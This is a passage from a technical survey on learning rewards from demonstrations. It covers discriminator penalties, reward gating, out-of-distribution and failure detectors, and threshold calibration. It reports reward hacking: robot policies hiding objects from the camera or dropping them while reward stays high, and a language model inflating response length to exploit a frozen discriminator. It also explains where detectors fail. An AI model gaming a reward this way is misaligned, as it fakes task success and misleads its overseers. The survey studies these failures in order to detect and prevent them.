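| Sweeping | Objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | Steps needed to learn | 79 | Failed |

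GAIL is roughly this method without the ranking term, so the table shows how much a progress reward helps a policy that already has a discriminator, but not how much the discriminator protects the progress reward. The relevant comparison for the latter is with ranking alone, one of the alternatives tested on eight simulated tasks. The full method clearly beat every alternative on four tasks, roughly matched the best alternative on two, and did worse than the best alternative on two.

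The discriminator also reacted to background changes and moving scenes, even with a frozen, pre-trained visual encoder. A robot working on a new tablecloth could therefore lose reward even if it did the task well.

### Treating the policy's states as unlabeled

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) traces part of this problem to the labels. GAIL labels every policy state as negative. This is reasonable while the policy performs poorly, but a good policy eventually produces states that look just like the demonstrator's. The discriminator is still trained to separate the two, so it relies on details such as lighting.

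They measured this effect on a task where a simulated arm lifts a toy banana. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it was trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of the others, which had been left out of training. An engineer can run the same test by setting aside some demonstrations and scoring them throughout training.

Their remedy is to treat the policy's states as unlabeled, meaning an unknown mixture of good and bad. Let η, the class prior, be the share of good states in the mixture. Let R₁(X) be the average loss from classifying the states in X as good, and R₀(X) the average loss from classifying them as bad. If the good states in the mixture are distributed like the demonstrations, then

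R₀(policy) = η R₀(demonstrations) + (1 − η) R₀(bad states).

Rearranging gives the loss on the bad states, which nobody has labelled, in terms of two quantities an engineer can compute. The discriminator minimizes

η R₁(demonstrations) + max(−β, R₀(policy) − η R₀(demonstrations)).

The difference inside the maximum estimates a loss, so it should not be negative, but a flexible network can push it below zero by memorizing the demonstrations. The maximum removes the incentive to go below −β, a small tolerance. (The paper also writes this loss out in logarithms, but that version swaps the demonstrations and the policy's states inside the maximum, so an engineer should implement the form above.)

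Xu and Denil used the discriminator in two ways. One replaces the discriminator in GAIL, which brought lifting close to the expert's performance and improved stacking without reaching it. The other protects a separately learned reward r by counting it only where the discriminator finds the state familiar:

r̂(s) = r(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

This gate requires non-negative rewards. Zakka and colleagues' reward is a negative squared distance to the goal, so its maximum is zero, and the gate would give an unfamiliar state the same score as a finished task. An engineer would have to shift such a reward upwards before applying the gate.

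### What the gate caught

To test the gate, they trained reward models on camera images labelled with the true reward. The images came from policies at every stage of learning, from random movement to mastery, so this training data was much broader than a set of successful demonstrations. Policies still found ways to exploit the ungated rewards:

- A two-legged walker held a walking pose without moving.
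- An arm dropped the object it was supposed to lift while the gripper was out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high.
- In a stacking task, the arm hid all the objects from the camera.

The gate removed the reward in all three cases. In the lifting task, it did so as soon as the gripper left the camera's view, before the arm dropped the object. No discriminator could have recognized the drop, because no camera image showed it. The gate responded to the unfamiliar image without a gripper, and would have withheld the reward even if the arm had kept hold of the object. A density ratio detects a failure only if the failure comes with something unusual in the discriminator's input.

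Xu and Denil also tried taking the lowest prediction from several reward models trained from different initial weights. On the walking task, this did better than a single model at first, but the policy later deteriorated because it reached states where none of the models was reliable. On the lifting task, the lowest prediction did about as well as a single model, while the gated reward came close to the true reward.

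The gate's strictness depends on η. In the ideal case, the loss above is lowest at D(s) = η ρ(s), so D exceeds 0.5 when ρ(s) > 1/(2η). With η = 0.1, a state passes only if it is more than five times as common in the demonstrations as in the policy's behaviour. With η = 0.9, a ratio of 0.56 is enough. As expected, discriminators in the experiments rejected nearly everything when η was low and accepted nearly everything when it was high. On the lifting task, η = 0.5 worked best.

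At η = 0.5 the threshold is ρ > 1, the same as for an ordinary discriminator trained on equal samples. With unlimited data the two gates would be the same, so the advantage of the unlabeled version probably comes from overfitting less on limited data.

The right η also changes during training, because a better policy produces more good states. Xu and Denil kept η fixed, chose it by trial and error, and left a principled method to later work. They could tell which value was best because they had the true reward and a set of known failures, neither of which is available to someone with only successful demonstrations.

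### Restricting where the policy goes, not how often

A penalty on the log ratio also discourages good behaviour that occurs more often than in the demonstrations. Suppose the bowl rests on the plate in 2% of the demonstration frames, because the recordings stop soon after success. A faster policy finishes early and spends half the episode with the bowl on the plate. The ratio there is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and the log ratio is −3.2, so the policy loses reward for staying in the goal state.

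*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by constraining only the support. It studies imitation from fixed recordings, with no learned task reward. One set of recordings is safe but possibly slow, another is fast but possibly unsafe, and a larger unlabeled set contains both kinds. The policy should match the fast behaviour as closely as possible while staying within the states and actions that the safe recordings cover.

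To estimate that support, they train a discriminator between the safe and the unlabeled data and threshold the resulting ratio. Recovering the ratio of safe to unsafe data would require η, which they call notoriously hard to identify. But both ratios rank states and actions the same way whatever η is, so a threshold on one is equivalent to some threshold on the other. They choose the threshold that rejects a fraction κ of the safe recordings, and use κ = 0.01 throughout their main benchmark.

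An engineer with only successful demonstrations could set a reward gate's cutoff in the same way, preferably using demonstrations the discriminator was not trained on. This limits how often the gate rejects familiar states but not how many bad states it accepts, which the engineer can measure only with examples of failure.

Across 38 simulated tasks, DexDICE stayed within the safety limit on 31 and had the highest return among the safe methods on 19. A version that penalized divergence from the safe recordings stayed within the limit on 32 tasks but had the highest return on only 9. On a wheeled robot that had to drive around two obstacles, DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, taking about 17 seconds and never coming too close to an obstacle. Copying only the safe recordings took 36 seconds and succeeded eight times.

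Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an ideal policy confined to the estimated support has no chance of visiting an unsafe state. The proof assumes that everything inside the safe recordings' support is safe and that the discriminator's error is small everywhere. The trained policy can put some probability on actions outside the support, so the guarantee does not fully cover it.

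### No overlap and too much detail

Early in training, the policy may share no states with the demonstrator. The ideal discriminator then outputs 0 for every state the policy visits, whether the arm is a centimetre from the demonstrated path or a metre away. The reward is equally bad everywhere the policy goes, so the policy cannot learn from it which way to move the arm.

The Wasserstein distance still works in this case, because it measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that the result depends on how the distance between two states is measured. For example, a state just behind a wall can be close to the goal in a straight line but a worse place to start than a state further away.

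They therefore train an encoder to represent which states can be reached from which others, freeze it, and measure distances between its features. They train the encoder on a small set of random movements, about 1% as large as the policy's later experience, and use no expert data. In simulated locomotion tasks, the method reached expert-level performance with a single demonstration.

In the gripper example, random movement would include dropped objects. Training an encoder on reachability would also favor recording y, because an empty gripper has to retrieve the object before it can finish. This remains a conjecture because the tests covered a maze and simulated bodies that walk or run, with no grasping.

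The opposite problem is a discriminator that separates the two samples too well. Blondé and colleagues describe how it can overfit to the demonstrations, leaving the reward with narrow peaks at the recorded states and little guidance between them. They add a gradient penalty, (‖∇D‖ − k)², to the loss so that D changes gradually as its input changes. This worked best of the remedies they tested, and policies trained without any such constraint did worst. They also discuss a later study by Orsini and colleagues, which trained more than 500,000 agents and found that ordinary regularization, such as dropout or weight decay, often works as well.

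Smoothing has a drawback here. If images of an empty gripper and a full one differ in only a few pixels, a discriminator whose output must change gradually may have to give them similar outputs.

### Ratios computed on collapsed features

Another way to keep a discriminator from using irrelevant detail is to give it only the encoder's features. If the encoder discards the tablecloth, the discriminator can't use it, but it also can't use anything else the encoder discards. We can work out exactly what the discriminator computes from these features.

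Let z be a feature vector, and take all the states s with φ(s) = z. The demonstrations' density at z is the sum of d_E(s) over these states, and the policy's density, p_π(z), is the sum of d_π(s). If the policy visits every one of these states at least occasionally, the ratio in feature space is

ρ_φ(z) = Σ d_E(s) / p_π(z) = Σ [d_π(s)/p_π(z)] · [d_E(s)/d_π(s)] = E_π[ρ(s) | φ(s) = z].

The fraction d_π(s)/p_π(z) is the share of the policy's visits to z that are visits to s. The ratio in feature space is therefore the average of the true ratios over the states with features z, weighted by how often the policy visits each state.

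Suppose the gripper example uses the encoder φ = x, and the policy and the demonstrations spend the same share of their time at the goal. If the policy arrives with an empty gripper half the time, a full gripper at the goal is twice as common in the demonstrations as under the policy, so its true ratio is 2. An empty gripper never appears there in the demonstrations, so its true ratio is 0. The average, weighted by how often the policy reaches each state, is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. The discriminator therefore outputs 0.5 for both states, the log ratio is 0, and the penalty has no effect.

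| Goal visits with an empty gripper | True ratio, full gripper | True ratio, empty gripper | Ratio computed on φ = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0 | 1 |

The last row breaks the condition for the averaging formula, because the policy never visits a state that the demonstrations contain. The true ratio is 0 in every state the policy reaches at the goal, but the ratio on features is still 1. In all three rows the true divergence KL(d_π ‖ d_E) is infinite, but the features do not differ at the goal. More demonstrations, more training or a larger discriminator on the same features would not change this.

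The same averaging can also help estimate how well one policy would perform from data collected by another. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (Pavse and Hanna, 2022) uses ratios for this, but they vary wildly across high-dimensional states, which makes the estimates noisy. In one example, merging two states with true ratios of about 0 and 100 gives a ratio of 1. Pavse and Hanna prove that merging states never increases the variance of the ratio.

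However, they require merged states to have the same reward, and a full and an empty gripper at the goal have different rewards. Merging these two states reduces the variance of the ratio over the policy's visits from 1 to 0 in the first row of the table, but it does so by removing the difference between success and failure.

So if the reward head and the discriminator share one frozen encoder, neither can detect a property the encoder discarded, and the penalty is missing where the reward ignores that property. A separate, broader encoder for the discriminator would at least make a penalty possible. The discriminator also has an advantage over the distance tests on frozen features that missed most unfamiliar classes within a domain, because it trains on the policy's own frames. If many of those frames show an empty gripper and the features record it, the discriminator can learn to detect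 it. But it can also learn to detect irrelevant changes, such as a new tablecloth.

### Language models and the choice of features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, apply the same idea to language models using human-readable features. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics, and the length. A logistic discriminator uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products to separate demonstrations from the policy's responses, and the reward is log D.

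The choice of features determines what this reward can detect. Wiliński and colleagues show that the best discriminator of this kind does no better than guessing if and only if the demonstrations and the policy have the same averages for all the features, their squares and their products. The reward then cannot distinguish the two, however different the texts are. For example, a response that invents a source earns the same reward as an honest one if the invention doesn't change its scores, topics or length.

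A model can still exploit features that the reward does include. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, then trained further on the reward from a frozen discriminator that had learned positive weights on length. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. If we ignore the products of length with other features, the weights for adult users imply that this increase alone multiplies D/(1 − D) by about ten.

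By the end, the discriminator's AUROC on held-out data had fallen to 0.076, meaning it almost always scored the policy's responses as more like demonstrations than the real demonstrations. The frozen discriminator had estimated a ratio for the policy's earlier responses, which no longer applied once the policy had changed. Like the linear head that kept rewarding the overshooting bowl, it extrapolated a trend beyond the data.

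Refitting the discriminator on the policy's recent responses stopped the growth, with length staying near 648 tokens and the AUROC near 0.54. Another language model judged the responses against those of the original model. Excluding ties, it preferred the refitted version's responses 85.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the frozen version and 79.0% for fine-tuning alone. When the researchers removed length from the features, freezing made little difference (83.7%, against 84.6% with refitting). The judge may be biased towards some styles or lengths, and the intervals around these figures do not include variation between training runs.

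Refitting works because it adds the policy's latest exploits to the discriminator's negative examples, much as push-back training does for a reward model. It can correct a feature's weight but cannot add a missing feature. Because refitting relies on the current policy's exploits, a discriminator that looks safe at the end of one training run offers little assurance for the next policy.

Giving the discriminator the full text instead brings back the problem of irrelevant detail. Wiliński and colleagues describe a concurrent method, VARL, which combines a discriminator with a check that the response is correct. When VARL's discriminator read whole stories, it relied on their length and training became unstable. Summarized features made training more stable, but the discriminator could not use anything the summaries left out.

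## Detecting when the policy has left the demonstrated states

A density ratio changes the reward during training. An engineer may also want a warning that the policy has left the demonstrated states, so they can decide how to respond. A test on a batch of rollouts can detect a slight change spread over many states, but it does not identify which states are responsible. Scoring each state separately identifies them but ignores how often the policy visits them.

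### Testing a batch of rollouts

The kernel two-sample test compares similarities within and between two sets of episodes. A kernel k(a, b) is a function that equals 1 when two feature vectors are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart, such as exp(−‖a − b‖²). If a and a′ come from the demonstrations and b and b′ from the policy, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is given by

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

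With this kernel and unlimited data, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Estimates from limited data are usually above zero even when the distributions match, so the engineer needs a permutation test to find out how large the MMD gets by chance. The test repeatedly shuffles the labels "demonstration" and "policy" and recomputes the MMD each time.

Suppose the gripper's average speed was 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres per second in four demonstrations, and 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 in four rollouts. The average similarity is 0.976 within each set (counting each episode's similarity to itself) and 0.377 between the sets, so MMD² = 0.976 + 0.976 − 2 × 0.377 = 1.198. There are 70 ways to split eight episodes into two labelled groups of four, and only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped give a value this large. If the policy moved like the demonstrator,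 the chance of such a result would be 2/70, or 2.9%. This is below the usual 5% cutoff, so the engineer concludes that the policy moves differently.

The classifier two-sample test trains a discriminator, like the one used to estimate a density ratio, on some of the episodes and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, the accuracy should be close to 50%. The engineer doesn't have to choose a kernel, because the classifier learns which features differ, but needs enough episodes to both train and test it.

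Both tests should shuffle or split whole episodes. If each of the eight episodes had 100 frames, shuffling individual frames would treat the data as 800 independent observations, and a chance difference between two episodes could look like overwhelming evidence.

A significant result doesn't mean anything is wrong, since the faster gripper may be better at the task. A batch can also look normal when something is wrong. If a policy drops its object once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in ten batches of 100 rollouts will contain a drop.

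### Scoring a single state

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a state's features to the closest features in the demonstrations, or to the k-th closest to reduce the effect of one odd frame. Suppose the encoder keeps both the gripper's progress, x, and whether it holds the object, y. A gripper that holds the object at the goal matches a demonstrated state exactly, while an empty gripper there is at a distance of 1 from the closest demonstrated state, ten times the gap between neighbouring demonstrated states.

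The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state's features are from the demonstrations' average, relative to how much the demonstrations vary in each direction:

M(s) = √((φ(s) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(s) − μ)),

where μ is the average feature vector and Σ the covariance matrix. If a feature never varies, Σ has no inverse. Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, avoid this by adding a constant to every variance, equal to a small number λ times the average variance.

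In the gripper demonstrations, x has a variance of 0.1 and y a variance of 0. With λ = 0.01, the constant is 0.0005, and the distance is 1.6 for a full gripper at the goal but 45 for an empty one. Narrow demonstrations therefore make this score extremely sensitive to y, provided the encoder keeps it, and just as sensitive to everything else that never varied, such as the colour of the tablecloth.

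Reconstruction error is the difference between an image and the version of it that an autoencoder trained on the demonstrations decodes from the features. Because the score uses the original image, it can detect something the features leave out. For example, a decoder that receives only x draws an object in every gripper, so it reconstructs an empty gripper incorrectly, though ordinary reconstruction errors elsewhere in the image can hide the difference. An autoencoder with too many features may also reconstruct unfamiliar images as accurately as familiar ones.

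Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and the predictor learns to reproduce the target's output on the demonstrations. The predictor is trained only on demonstrated states, so its error tends to be larger on states unlike them. Researchers first used this error as a bonus to make reinforcement learning agents explore.

### Caution in best-of-N selection

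Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turned the exploration bonus into a penalty. They applied it to best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grows, the winner is more likely to be an unusual response that the reward model overrates. Their method, caution, picks the response with the highest value of

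r(s) − λ‖P(s) − T(s)‖²,

where s is the prompt with a response, r is the learned reward, T is the target and P is the predictor. The target is an internal layer of the frozen reward model instead of a random network. They trained the predictor on responses that the language model itself wrote to practice problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. This required no labels for which responses were correct.

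A 3-billion-parameter Llama model then generated up to 512 responses per test problem. Each cell below gives the percentage of problems answered correctly at the best N and at N = 512.

| Test problems | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
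| BigBench-Hard (other reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, which the predictor had not trained on, picking the most typical response using the penalty alone worked better than combining the penalty with the reward.

Some of the gain from the penalty may come from favouring the usual format, which happens to go with correct answers on these problems. In an example from the paper, a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. A short, correct answer to another problem, in the right format, rose from 976th to first.

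The choice of target mattered a great deal. At the best penalty strength, caution scored 81.0% on GSM8K with N = 512, while a version with a random target scored 74.9%. Larger predictors had about half the error of smaller ones on the target features, but their final accuracy was lower, at 78 to 80% compared with 81 to 82%. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can become so good at reproducing the target that it also reproduces it on unfamiliar responses.

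Best-of-N selection is a milder test than training a policy, because training could produce new responses that have both a high reward and a low prediction error.

### FAIL-Detect

Robotics researchers use similar scores to warn that a policy is about to fail. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) compares nine scores for policies that imitate demonstrations. Its method, FAIL-Detect, trains a score only on successful demonstrations and sets the alarm threshold from the policy's successful rollouts.

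The most consistent score came from a network trained to turn the demonstrations' observations into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the network's output vector, which should be typical of Gaussian noise for a familiar observation and tends to be larger for an unfamiliar one. In simulation, RND was the next most consistent, and a clustering method that measures the distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres in the policy's image features did much worse.

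Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left unflagged. Guessing gives 50%. The best detection score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% on four simulated tasks and 74% on two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. An engineer who had to choose one detection score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

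In a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, the score jumped when the nut slipped from the gripper. This is close to the failure in the gripper example, but the score was computed from joint and gripper readings as well as image features. Xu and colleagues observed that learned scores sometimes relied more on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. A gripper that loses its nut can close further, so the score may have jumped because of those readings, and a detector that used only images might have missed the slip.

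STAC is an earlier method that uses the MMD. At every step, it samples 256 possible action sequences and compares them with the previous step's samples over the time steps that both cover. A large difference suggests that the policy has changed its plan. In the same tests, STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for the noise-based score, and it usually raised the alarm only after a successful attempt would have finished.

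### Newer detectors for control

The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are widely scattered. It measures unfamiliarity by applying RND to the policy's image features. Across five tasks, the combination had a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 67% for RND alone and 74% for action scatter alone.

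Requiring both signals avoids some false alarms, because a policy can handle many unfamiliar scenes without difficulty. But it may be a poor defence against reward exploitation. If reinforcement learning has trained a policy to drop the object and drive to the goal, the policy may do so with very consistent actions, so the second condition would block the alarm.

Another approach is to check whether the next state follows normally from the current state and action. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments with faults in sensors, motors or physics. Their detector contrasts a forward model, which predicts the next state, with a model that reconstructs the previous state. It reached an average AUROC of 0.958 for distinguishing states after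 a fault from normal ones. The forward model alone was not significantly worse on this measure and detected faults sooner, so they recommend using it alone.

They also found a flaw in the usual way of testing such detectors. Scores often drift upwards during an episode even when nothing has changed, so comparing frames from after a fault with frames from before it credits the detector for this drift. Tested this way, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect faults in runs that had none. Mittag and colleagues avoid this by comparing each frame with the frame at the same time step in a matching normal run. In an earlier study, this correction had reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

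A transition model can also miss unfamiliar states, since a policy can enter them while every step is still predictable. An empty gripper moving towards the goal obeys the same physics as any other moving arm, so the model may detect nothing unusual after the gripper drops the object.

Training on failures as well as successes can improve detection. Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FIERCE*, trained a model on labelled examples of both to estimate the risk that an attempt will fail. On held-out tasks, it separated failed from successful rollouts with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.763 for RND and 0.577 for FAIL-Detect's noise-based score. Its lead was smaller when the methods saw only the first half of each rollout, with 0.693 for FIERCE, 0.652 for RND and 0.654 for the noise-based score. Tan and colleagues subtract the estimated risk from the reward during training, but caution that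 the estimate may not stay accurate once the policy changes.

### Setting a threshold

Each of these scores needs a threshold, which conformal prediction can set from held-out demonstrations. The engineer records the highest score in each of n held-out episodes, sorts these values from lowest to highest, and uses the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. A new demonstration then exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm with probability at most α.

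With 19 held-out episodes and α = 0.05, the position is 19, so the threshold is the highest recorded value. A new demonstration is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible ranks, and it sets off a false alarm only if it takes the top one. With ten episodes, the formula gives position 11, which doesn't exist. No finite threshold set from ten episodes can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11.

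This argument requires the old and new episodes to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of their scores is equally likely. It also requires episodes that the detector did not train on. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee needs separate training and calibration data, but used the same rollouts for both because this worked well in practice.

A single threshold can be too loose early in an episode and too strict later, since scores drift. FAIL-Detect therefore sets a threshold for each time step, after splitting the calibration episodes into two groups. It uses the first group to compute the average score μₜ at each time step t and a scale sₜ for how much scores vary at that step. For each episode in the second group, it finds the largest value of (score − μₜ)/sₜ over all time steps. It then takes a high quantile h of these maxima and sets the threshold at time t to μₜ +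 h·sₜ. (The paper's appendix prints score − μₜ with its sign reversed, which would measure how far scores fall below the average.) Because h is computed from each episode's maximum, the guarantee covers whole episodes.

Calibrating on single frames from 20 episodes of 100 frames each gives 2,000 scores, but they contain far less information than 2,000 independent samples would. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a demonstration recorded in dim light may have 100 high scores in a row.

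The false-alarm rate per frame also does not determine the rate per episode. Suppose 5% of normal frames exceed the threshold. If the frames were independent, 99.4% of 100-frame episodes would contain at least one false alarm. If all the frames in an episode always crossed the threshold together, only 5% would. The rate for real episodes lies somewhere in between.

Römer and colleagues tested per-step and whole-episode thresholds, aiming for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. With a separate threshold for each time step, which has no whole-episode guarantee, their detector flagged 35% of successful rollouts. With two kinds of whole-episode threshold, it flagged 13% and 16%. These rates are still above the target, partly because some of the successes took place in altered scenes that the calibration did not include. The per-step threshold caught 91% of failures, compared with 59% and 72%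 for the whole-episode thresholds.

During reinforcement learning the guarantee is weaker still, because the policy's rollouts are not exchangeable with the demonstrations and change with every update. In Xu and colleagues' real-robot experiments, thresholds from familiar scenes sometimes flagged nearly every successful rollout in an unfamiliar scene. Thresholds from successes in the new scene worked better, but an engineer has to obtain those successes first. *SAFECAST* (2026) investigates whether deliberately altered examples can make such detectors more robust. Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only false alarms on normal behaviour, not missed failures.

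### What an encoder leaves for a detector to find

A better threshold cannot recover information that the detector's input lacks. Under the data-processing inequality, applying the same function to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. This holds for detectors because any rule based on the representation φ(s) is also a rule based on the state s, so the best rule based on s must be at least as good.

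Given equal numbers of states from the demonstrator and the policy, a detector can tell them apart with accuracy of at most ½ + ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose that at the goal the demonstrator's gripper is always full and the policy's is always empty, and that only y records this. A detector that uses both x and y can be right every time because TV is 1, but one that uses only φ = x can't beat guessing because TV is 0. However much data there is, this limit applies to the MMD, distances in feature space and prediction error on features. Reconstruction error can escape it because it also uses the original image.

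Raw inputs contain everything the robot recorded, but a practical detector may be unable to use all of that information, so the inequality does not by itself make them the better choice. They can work well when they are short state vectors, such as joint positions and speeds, and most of the environments that Mittag and colleagues tested used such vectors. Images are harder because distances between raw images depend heavily on lighting and camera position. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) also cites findings that models of image probability can rate unfamiliar images as more probable than their training images.

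Römer and colleagues prefer the policy's features to images, because unusual features are a better sign of failure. This makes sense for predicting what a policy will do, since the policy chooses actions the same way in two states with the same features. That reasoning does not carry over to a learned reward, which can be wrong for an empty gripper because the features match those of a full one.

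Yu and colleagues found that their reward model's own features made a much better target than a random network. This does not contradict the point above. Their reward model used features pretrained on broad text, so it probably kept many distinctions that an encoder trained on a few hundred similar videos would lose.

An independent encoder does not share the reward model's blind spots. Because frozen general-purpose features succeeded at detecting images from unfamiliar domains, Yang and colleagues argued that the field should look for better representations instead of better detection algorithms. But those features did poorly on changes within a familiar domain, which are closer to the case of an empty gripper.

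An engineer can stage a few failures, for instance by removing the object from the gripper at the goal, and compute the same nearest-neighbour score on the raw robot readings, the demonstration-trained features and the independent features. If the score separates the staged failures from successes on the other two inputs but not on the demonstration-trained features, the encoder has probably lost the distinction. This test covers only failures that someone thought to stage, and none of the studies here ran it on a reward that a policy had learned to exploit.

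### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that using a supervised classifier's features to detect out-of-distribution inputs is misconceived. Such a detector tests whether the features are unusual, but an engineer wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution, and the answers can differ.

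A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs features that overlapped heavily with those of cats, because its training had never required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To measure how much of the detection error comes from the features, researchers trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Ordinary detectors are not trained on the unfamiliar images, so the researchers treat this classifier's accuracy as an upper limit and call its remaining error irreducible. On a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs, that error was more than 5% even with the largest DINOv2 encoder. "Irreducible" is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

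Irrelevant features cause a different problem. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image hurt with others, so nobody can select them in advance. In the gripper example, the difficulty is giving y a large weight without giving the tablecloth the same weight.

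Modelling the probability of familiar data does not solve this either. In an example from the paper, familiar and unfamiliar values are normally distributed with variance 1, but their means are 0 and 2 respectively. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same low probability, although an unfamiliar value is far more likely to be 2 than −2. Using that model as a detector gives an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging high values instead gives 0.92, but this requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar values lie.

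Some of the poor results in this field come from benchmark errors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark that mistakenly included a class from the training data among its unfamiliar images. Correcting the mistake raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this as an addition to the critique, though, and acknowledges that a large gap remains between detectors with and without unfamiliar examples.

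General-purpose encoders partly solve this problem because they learn more than the distinctions that one set of labels requires. *Scaling Pretrained Representations* tests two label-free detectors on 59 combinations of encoder and task, and argues for this approach based on the results. Li and colleagues accept that broader pretraining helps, but found that it reduced the overlap between features very slowly.

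Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the principled score is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is under two distributions. Li and colleagues reach a similar formula. The designer of an image classifier usually has no examples from the second distribution, but someone training a policy gets them from every rollout. A discriminator or a two-sample test on the policy's latest states can therefore compare the two distributions directly, much as the linear classifier with access to unfamiliar images did. This does not justify using a score fitted once to the demonstrations, and it does not help if the features fail to distinguish demonstrated states from new ones.

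### Unfamiliar states and wrong rewards

Even a perfect answer to whether a state is unfamiliar would leave open whether its reward is wrong. All four combinations can occur:

| | Reward is right | Reward is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detector treats the state as familiar | Upright bowl on the plate | Upside-down bowl, if the encoder discards orientation |
| Detector flags the state as unfamiliar | Gripper moving pens one at a time | Bowl pushed past the plate |

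A new and better solution belongs in the lower left cell. The detector flags it for the same reason it flags the overshooting bowl, and a set of successful demonstrations contains nothing that distinguishes the two. If the detector's score is used to lower the reward, training will push the policy back towards the demonstrator's way of doing the task. This matters most for methods such as D-REX, which are meant to outperform the demonstrator.

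Römer and colleagues tried to measure the distinction by grouping rollouts by whether the scene had changed and whether the robot succeeded. Their RND score was lower on average for successes in altered scenes than for failures in ordinary ones, as it should be. The clustering method's average scores also differed between successes and failures, but it still flagged 76% of successful rollouts. Using that score as a penalty would have reduced the reward for most of the robot's successes, and using it to choose videos for human review would mainly have wasted the reviewer's time.

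## Measuring uncertainty in the reward head with the encoder fixed

A shift detector measures how unfamiliar a state is, so it flags both the gripper that moves pens one at a time and the bowl pushed past the plate. Another approach measures how well the data determine the reward. An engineer fits many reward heads that all explain the same data, then checks whether they agree about a new state. If they disagree, the data don't determine the reward for that state. Researchers call this uncertainty epistemic because more data of the right kind would remove it.

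### Sampling reward heads

The method that Brown and colleagues used for their Atari games, Bayesian REX, samples thousands of reward heads on one frozen encoder. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, had proposed the same idea a year earlier. It works as follows:

1. Train the encoder on 12 ranked demonstrations and freeze it.
2. Compute the likelihood of the rankings under a weight vector w, which is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities (with β = 1) over all 66 pairs of demonstrations.
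3. Sample many vectors w, each with a probability proportional to its likelihood.
4. Run the policy in question 100 times and average its feature totals to get Φ_π.
5. Compute the return w·Φ_π for every sampled w. The mean is the predicted return, and the 5th percentile is a lower bound.

The third step uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible weights. At each step, the walk proposes a vector near the current w by adding random noise and rescaling the result to length 1. If the proposal makes the rankings more likely, the walk moves there. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the proposal's likelihood divided by the current one. Suppose there is only one pair and the current w gives the better demonstration 2 more units of reward than the worse one, for a likelihood of 0.88. A proposal that gives the better demonstration 2 fewer units than the worse one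 has a likelihood of 0.12, so the walk accepts it 0.12/0.88, or about 14%, of the time. Brown and colleagues took 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th, which leaves 9,750 heads.

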